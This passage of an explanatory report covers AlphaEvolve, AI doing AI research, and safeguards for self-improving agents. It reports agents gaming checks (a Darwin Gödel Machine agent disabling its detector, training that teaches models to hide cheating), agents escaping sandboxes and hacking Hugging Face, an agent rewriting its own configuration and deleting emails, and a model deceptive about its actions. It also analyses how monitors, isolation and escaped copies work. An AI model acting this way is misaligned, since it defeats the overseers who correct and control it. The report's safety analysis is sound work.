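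The developers kept 29 new tests after removing duplicates. A later edit that brought back one of the old errors would therefore fail a test, even if the developers had forgotten why the repair was there.

### SapFix at Facebook

At Facebook, a testing tool called Sapienz examined the company's Android apps and reported the lines of code at fault. SapFix then generated and tested possible repairs, and an engineer decided whether to use them. Facebook's *Getafix* describes a third tool, which learned common repairs from engineers' past work and supplied them to SapFix. Engineers found these proposals easier to review because they resembled repairs people had made before.

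Facebook reported in *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* that reviewers had accepted some of SapFix's patches and released them. SapFix was still in development, so it was too early to know how well the patches would work over time. Facebook also reported that about three quarters of Sapienz's reports led to fixes. Developers made those fixes, so the figure is evidence that Sapienz found real faults but not that SapFix could repair them.

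*Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), a workshop report, names Janus Manager and SapFix among several systems in use and calls for studies of the developers who work with them. Such studies could measure how often tired reviewers approve plausible but wrong repairs, a rate that neither company's account includes.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sometimes found loopholes in mathematical evaluators, has also produced code for Google's own computers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. A user writes an evaluator, supplies a working but possibly crude program, and marks the parts of the code that may change. The system then repeats these steps:

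1. It draws a parent program and several other programs from an archive.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, along with any background the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent, and the system applies them to make a child.
4. The evaluator runs the child, and the system stores the result in the archive.

The version in the 2025 paper used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. Like the six-legged robot's collection of gaits, the archive keeps good solutions of different kinds instead of only the best one. The evaluator can start with easy tests and run the tests that need more computing only on candidates that pass. This matters because a single candidate may take around 100 hours of computing to evaluate.

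Novikov and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. One version kept giving the language model the original program instead of building on earlier results, and did worse on both mathematical tasks they used. Building on earlier results therefore contributed to the system's progress, along with the language model's proposals.

The user's part of the work can be the hardest. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, about an encryption project on Google's AI chips, a programmer supplies the instructions, the first program and the evaluator. The specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering unstated constraints and changing what they asked the system to do, so much of the work went into deciding what a good result would be.

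### Google's reported results

Google's best-documented use of AlphaEvolve is in Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the amount free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The formula ranks the first machine higher. On the second, the job would leave 72 gigabytes of memory free but only 2 cores to use it.

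Google selected the formula in a simulator built from past workloads and tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. It then deployed the formula across its data centres, where measurements agreed with the simulator. The table lists this and the other industrial results in the 2025 paper.

| Use | Check on the evolved code | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | Recent workloads not used in the search, then measurement in service | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
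| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | Half of the recorded input sizes kept for testing | This calculation runs 23% faster; training takes 1% less time |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Chip designers verified that it still worked | Removes unnecessary bits |
| FlashAttention, a routine that language models use to process text | Random inputs, then proof by experts that it was correct for all inputs | Routine runs 32% faster, and the surrounding code 15% faster |

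In the first two cases, engineers protected the essential constraint by limiting what could evolve. Borg had already excluded machines that couldn't run the job, so the worst a bad formula could do was rank suitable machines poorly. In the matrix calculation, AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the mathematical operation. The warehouse robot, by contrast, lost its two-metre rule because selection could act on it.

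The data-centre result also has the longest reported follow-up. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the formula had been in use for more than a year and was continuously recovering 0.7 percent of resources. This is good evidence that the formula stayed effective, although the figure comes from Google and the announcement gives no month-by-month results.

The chip result is less impressive because software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip might have been just as efficient without AlphaEvolve. Google's estimates of the engineering time needed for the matrix calculation also differ. The paper gives several months and the announcement gives weeks, compared with days of automated search.

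A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system had become a regular tool for designing AI chips. Google put one of the system's circuits into its next generation of these chips. The system also reduced the extra data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20 percent, and suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage software needs by nearly 9 percent. It found better rules for managing fast temporary storage in two days, where earlier work had taken months.

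The same update describes uses outside Google. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its large models, and FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 percent, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, those routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year before the change. These results come from Google's account of its own product, and Google had good reason to feature successes. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) had announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026.

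### A partial loop

Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, and one of those changes reduced the time it takes to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve has therefore helped to produce the models that run its later versions. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger model, so improving Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve's search.

But faster training doesn't by itself make a model better at writing programs. AlphaEvolve benefits only if Google uses the savings to build a better model, and the savings from this change are small. If the matrix calculation runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes 19 percent less time. If that reduces total training time by 1 percent, the calculation originally took about 5 percent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent.

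Further savings would have to come from other parts of training, and people would have to choose the problems and provide the evaluators. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback takes months. They suggest that developers could train new models on the results of AlphaEvolve's searches, which would connect the searches to the next model more directly than saving training time does.

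Google's accounts include no swap test between old and new versions of AlphaEvolve. They show that AlphaEvolve has contributed to its own development, but not that these contributions have made it better at finding further improvements.

### How much research AI does

AI systems can also help develop their successors without evolutionary search, by writing code and running experiments for the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much this speeds up AI development. One benchmark, for example, tests whether a system can reproduce a published result from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, but reproducing a known result is only part of developing a new model.

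In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

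Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was at AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, testing a solution and putting it into use without a person.

The word "leads" can be misleading, because a person still decides what Claude should work on. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses an even stronger verb. The index also depends on how Anthropic classifies its own work. The company based it on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. If employees recorded Claude's work in more detail, the measured share might rise even if the work stayed the same.

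The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, and its index is consistent with that. If the work at AL4 used to take 26 percent of the company's research time and now took none, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the overall speed by accelerating 90 percent of the work, AI would have to make that part 2.25 times as fast, because the other 10 percent would still take the same time.

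This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which describes how the unimproved part of a process limits the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The Decoder's headline for the same announcement, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher share. Neither percentage measures how much useful research the code made possible.

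In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. This claim and Anthropic's don't show which company is ahead, because Anthropic counts shares of its work, while OpenAI describes the length and type of task its system can complete.

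### Where people still decide

In all these systems, people set the main goals. Google's engineers decide that AlphaEvolve should save computing resources, and Anthropic's staff decide what Claude should work on. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on a path where AI makes small companies far more productive while people still control the direction. The company distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors.

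Approval varies more. The developers of Janus Manager examined about one repair a week, and experts checked AlphaEvolve's version of FlashAttention for every possible input. In August 2026, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far too many for people to approve each action. According to Raj, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or at least 21,000.

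A second monitor reviews actions that agents have already taken. It flags about 100,000 records a week, and after further automated review, about 50 reach a person. Human oversight of most of this work therefore depends on whether the monitors select the right cases. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the blocking monitor misses much of what they attempt. The number of blocked actions doesn't show which is true, but researchers could find out by deliberately inserting harmful actions to test the monitor.

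A company can also stop at least part of its AI development. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training, but only after discovering that its models had hacked Hugging Face systems. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators inspect its systems and data. They could check how often employees reject or reverse agents' work, which would be a better measure of human control than the number of supervisors.

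### Measuring whether gains last

Google could find out whether the Borg formula still helps by returning a small, randomly chosen group of machines to the old formula for a week and comparing them with the rest. Jobs and hardware have changed since the first measurement, so comparing this year's efficiency with the efficiency measured then would mix those changes with the formula's effect. Two groups running in the same week would face similar conditions. Repeating the test every year would show whether the advantage was growing or shrinking.

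A similar test could measure AI's effect on research. A company could randomly assign comparable projects to teams with and without agents, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams used agents. The projects would have to run long enough to include the time spent correcting mistakes. The company could also give each month's agents the same tasks, designed so that speed conflicts with an important constraint. If later agents finished more projects but broke the constraint more often, the index could rise while goal preservation declined.

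## Safeguards and the tests of them

Repeating the same tests every month can show that an agent has started to break a constraint, but customers may already be using that version. Developers also want to stop a harmful change before later versions inherit it. The evidence is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | What remains untested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
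| Safety in the score, or as a requirement | Short searches, with mixed results | Long lineages of capable agents |
| Hidden and held-out tests | Many experiments on task performance | Safety tests that stay secret over thousands of rounds |
| Statistical acceptance rules | Experiments on task scores | Use with safety constraints |
| A part the agent cannot change | Engineering practice and reported failures | Resistance to a much more capable agent |
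| Recorded lineages and rollback | Case reports | Recovery from slow value drift |
| Isolation | Attack exercises and real escapes | Isolation that lasts as agents improve |
| Human approval | Use with small numbers of changes | Approval of thousands of versions |
| Control over reproduction | None from evolving AI | The whole proposal |

### Safety in the score or as a requirement

The warehouse robot's owners could protect its two-metre rule by subtracting a penalty from a robot's score when it comes too close to people. If a robot that ignores the rule carries 25 crates an hour and one that obeys it carries 20, a penalty of 6 lowers the first robot's score to 19, and selection favours the second. But if a mutation lets the rule-breaker carry 27 crates, it scores 21, and robots that ignore the rule start to spread again. If the owners make the rule a fixed requirement instead, they discard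 every robot that breaks it, however many crates it carries.

Both methods depend on what the evaluator can detect. Banning certain behaviour helped in some GenProg cases, but one Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score for honest tool use by disabling the detector.

Training a system on a score can also teach it to avoid detection. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers penalize models for exploiting their test environments, but not show the models' step-by-step reasoning to automated graders. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, training would favour models that cheat without mentioning it.

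In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, published at a 2026 machine learning conference, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the search close to behaviour known to be safe. They also suggest limiting how much can change from one version to the next, which would make each change easier to inspect. They report no experiments on either idea, and even with a limit on each step, many small changes in the same direction could add up to a large one.

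### Hidden and held-out tests

Developers can check whether a system's gains carry over to new tasks by testing it on tasks kept out of the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot, for example, was smaller on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search. Hiding a safety test from the agent serves a similar purpose, but the agent may still control something the test relies on, such as a log.

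Held-out tests become less useful each time a developer uses them to choose a version. Suppose a developer tries 100 useless changes on the same 200 tasks and keeps each one that raises the score. The agent never sees the tasks, but the surviving changes are those that happen to suit them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from tasks that earlier rounds have already used. The researchers have to choose the size of the correction, and their guarantee holds only if the true bias from reusing tasks is no larger than the correction.

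A test may also leave out the situations in which a system fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

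### The risk over 100 changes

Suppose an agent accepts 100 changes to itself, and each has a 1 percent chance of being harmful without anyone noticing. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such change is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. To keep that probability near 5 percent, the developer must reduce the chance for each change to 0.05 percent, since 1 − 0.9995^100 is 4.9 percent.

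The number of tests needed depends on what counts as harmful. Suppose a change is harmful if the new version breaks a safety rule in at least 1 percent of the situations it will meet. A version that fails in exactly 1 percent has a 0.99^n chance of passing n tests without a failure. Keeping that chance at or below 0.05 percent takes at least ln(0.0005)/ln(0.99) tests, which rounds up to 757. A developer who accepted a 5 percent risk for a single change would need only 299. Testing all 100 changes to the stricter standard takes 75,700 tests.

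Changes the developer rejects also count towards the total risk, because each test gives a harmful change another chance to pass by luck. If the agent proposes 1,000 changes to get 100 accepted, the limit per test falls to 0.005 percent and the number of tests per proposal rises to 986.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent the situations the agent will meet. Suppose that the 760 tests cover only 76 situations, each worded in ten ways, and the agent responds the same way to all ten wordings. A version that fails in 1 percent of situations then has a 47 percent chance of passing every test. If the tests leave out a kind of situation, passing any number of them gives no evidence of how the agent will act in it.

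Strict tests also reject good changes. A version that fails in one situation out of 1,000 fails a tenth as often as the limit allows, but it has a 53 percent chance of failing at least one of the 757 tests.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of error budget to performance improvements. Its system requires a test that compares the new version with the current one on fresh data, instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs. Before each test, the system freezes both versions and sets a limit on the chance of accepting a change that doesn't help. The limits add up to no more than a chosen total, such as 5 percent, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most that total, even if each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones.

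One schedule sets the limit for the kth test at 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and about 0.045 percent for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the limits never add up to more than 5 percent, however long the agent runs. But later changes need stronger evidence. In a simulation with at most 512 observations per test, the test accepted a modest real improvement 28.7 percent of the time with a limit of 5 percent, but only 4.6 percent of the time with the limit for the tenth test.

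Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a program that calculates integrals and can change how finely it divides them. For each acceptance rule, they did 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each.

| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a useless or harmful change (%) | Problems solved at the end (%) | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of eight comparisons | 76.5 | 75.8 | 320 |
| Separate 5 percent limit for each test | 0 | 77.7 | 2,634 |
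| Shared 5 percent budget | 0 | 77.7 | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.2 | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but the shared budget did no better than a separate limit for each test. When the researchers required more accurate answers, the quick check also made no mistakes and reached the same final result with about a third of the comparisons. In other simulations, the shared budget lowered the share of runs that accepted a change by mistake from almost 4 percent to at most 0.2 percent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes, so the final results were worse.

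The researchers then used the rule while training an image classifier. It accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the confirmation test. It rejected the next change, which had gained 0.4 points during development but lost 0.02 points in confirmation. Two decisions are too few to show how often the rule would fail over a long lineage. Wu and colleagues now treat the longer training runs from the original 2025 version of their paper as exploratory, because the evidence doesn't show that every reported acceptance met the standard.

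### Limiting the share of bad changes

TRUST, the system that Gao and colleagues developed, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by a set amount or more. One such change raises this share less when it is among ten accepted changes than when it is the only one, so TRUST can take more risk on each test as it accepts more changes. If it allots 0.2 percentage points of its total error allowance to a test, the chance of a wrong acceptance can be 0.2 percent before it has accepted anything and 2 percent after nine acceptances. A language model helps decide how much of the allowance each proposal gets, but it can't exceed the total, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

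The researchers tested TRUST on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, with two foundation models. When the agent accepted every change that raised its score, an average of 45.6 percent of accepted changes were worse than the version they replaced. With TRUST, the figure was 2.8 percent. The largest drop from an earlier peak score shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 0.05, and the agents still gained 24.8 points on average.

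These results are stronger evidence that the systems kept their performance than that they kept their goals, because the tests measured only task scores. A limit on the share of bad changes would also be a poor way to protect a serious safety constraint. Under a 5 percent limit, five of 100 accepted changes could be harmful, and one may be enough to remove the constraint.

Tolerating small losses creates another risk, because the losses can add up. If a rule permits any loss smaller than 1 percentage point, twenty changes that each lose 0.9 points could all pass and together lose 18. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical prediction software, in which Jean Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline "bio-creep". A developer can limit it by also comparing each new version with the original.

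### A part the agent cannot change

An acceptance rule is worthless if the agent can edit the rule, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used. Wu and colleagues therefore put all three in a protected layer that proposed changes can't alter. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent without a fixed component can change the mechanism that checks it.

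Labelling code as protected isn't enough if the software doesn't enforce the lock, which it didn't in the OpenEvolve search. A control on separate computers is harder for an agent to reach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop further model output from its research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to write its own. Somebody still has to notice the problem in time, because the 35 seconds start only when the command is given.

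The protected part also can't improve along with the agent. This is a problem when a fixed evaluator becomes too easy or too narrow, which is why the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a new evaluator needs its own justification, because good results under the old one are no evidence that the new one is sound.

### Records and rollback

Records help developers find a harmful change and return to an earlier version. Recorded code changes showed that the Darwin Gödel Machine had disabled its detector, and lineage records helped Ofria stop his Avida programs from evading their test.

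Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. If the agent had saved a copy every night, its user could have found the first faulty version by testing the middle copy, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This would take at most four tests for 14 copies and ten for 1,000. The method works only if the fault persists once it appears and the test detects it reliably. Gradual drift may have no identifiable first faulty version.

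An agent that can edit its records can hide a change. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can overwrite them. A record can't undo what an agent has already done, however. In another case cited by Sheth and colleagues, OpenClaw lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting a user's emails. Restoring the instruction would have stopped further deletions but would not have recovered the emails already deleted.

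### Isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach while it runs or changes itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers used in training: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company regularly has its strongest models try to break out.

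Agents have already escaped from weaker safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown flaw in an internal software service to reach the internet, and then hacked Hugging Face. After that incident, the company decided not to rely on sandboxing alone. On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access because the system that looks up internet addresses was misconfigured. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

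The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. In a simulation of the July incident, the new system would have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew how that attack had worked, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the real incident in September. Monitors flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

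Combining isolation with monitoring helps most when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose isolation blocks 99 percent of escape attempts and a monitor detects 71 percent of them, the same as the proportion of harmful outputs caught in the SEABench experiment. If the failures are independent, 29 of every 10,000 attempts will succeed unnoticed. If every agent that can escape can also fool the monitor, that number rises to 100.

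### Human approval

A frontier training run is much harder to judge than one of Janus Manager's small repairs, and OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 set out a formal procedure for doing so. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team first writes an argument that the run is safe. A member of another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and independently estimates the risk, and the first team has to respond. Finally, senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run.

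Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a serious fault. If any one reviewer can veto the run, the chance of stopping it is 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent under a majority vote. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers read the same documents and may all miss the same fault. Individual vetoes also stop more safe runs.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that approval can stop a successor that has lost some of its predecessor's good behaviour. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held the model back because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A company can examine a few such releases a year in depth. The Darwin Gödel Machine made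 80 agents in two weeks, so reviewers of a similar system would have to rely on automated tests to choose which versions to examine.

### Control over reproduction

In 2021 Gusz Eiben and colleagues proposed keeping the reproduction of evolving robots under human control. This might be practical. In the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, every new robot needs a printer and an assembly arm, so whoever runs these machines can stop reproduction by switching them off.

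Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend similar control over AI, centralized and, in HUN-REN's words, "absolute and complete". Software is much harder to control this way because copying it takes only its files and a suitable computer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the biologists' argument that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Control like a breeder's would lower the risk, but escape would always be possible.

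In a simple model, whether an escaped system can persist depends on how many copies each system makes of itself before someone deletes it. If that number varies at random, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, one escape has about an 18 percent chance of starting a lineage that never dies out. Ten separate escapes have an 86 percent chance of starting at least one such lineage. If faster deletion lowers the average to 0.9, every lineage eventually dies out.

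In this model, control doesn't have to be complete as long as people delete copies faster than the copies multiply. But the model assumes that the copies never change. If each system makes an average of 0.9 copies before it is deleted, an escape still produces an average of ten systems, including the first, and any of them might acquire a change that helps it avoid deletion. This possibility is the best reason for stricter control, although nobody has yet measured how often escaped AI copies itself or how often such changes occur.

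### Control and creativity

Every safeguard that rejects harmful changes will also reject some useful ones. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a tension between control and creativity in open-ended AI, which keeps producing new things without a fixed final goal. People use such systems to find solutions they can't specify themselves, so they also can't specify every dangerous result in advance.

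A rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off the line of versions that led to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping weaker versions in an isolated archive and applying the rule only before a version goes into use.

Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can maximize speed, novelty and safety together. They point out that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users and 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. These figures fit their argument but don't prove it, because there is no slower-growing registry for comparison. The acceptance experiments also support the argument to some extent, since the more reliable rules needed many more comparisons.

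Sheth and colleagues argue that a system's safety approval can become outdated. By their definition, an open-ended system will always produce later results that are harder to predict from today's knowledge, so tests of today's version can't show that all its successors are safe. Unpredictable results need not be harmful, though. A program that writes ever more surprising melodies would meet the definition without endangering anyone, and Sheth and colleagues accept looser control for art and games.

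Sheth and colleagues answer several objections in their position paper. One is that groups of agents may develop cooperation without anyone imposing it. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last elsewhere, and the misleading signals that evolved in some of Floreano's robot colonies support this reply. Another objection is that open-ended search can improve safety by finding attacks on which to train other systems. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say the search itself still needs safeguards. Critics also argue that constraints may fail or slow useful research. Sheth and colleagues propose analysing risks early rather than restricting all development, which leaves open how much delay a given safeguard is worth.

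### Company rules

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

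Under the guidelines, a training run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. It also promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model. An agent that rewrites its harness without changing its weights would therefore fall outside them. OpenAI's wider policy partly fills this gap. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. These reviews could examine an agent's ability to modify itself, but detecting changes made after the last review would depend on monitoring.

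Anthropic's 2025 policy also called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. A company can end such commitments by dropping the policy.

### Laws and proposed limits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 1, 2026 (TensorFeed). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit that law and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models, but to internally used models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Much of an agent's self-improvement could happen inside a company before release, so under this framework it would depend largely on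 the company's own rules.

Companies have proposed shared standards to fill such gaps. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 1, 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a set threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

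OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

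Perplexity would also miss most of the self-improvement in the harness experiments. ELITE, for example, improved its agents without changing the foundation model's weights, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same. A threshold for self-evolving agents would have to include tests of the whole agent, repeated as its harness changes.
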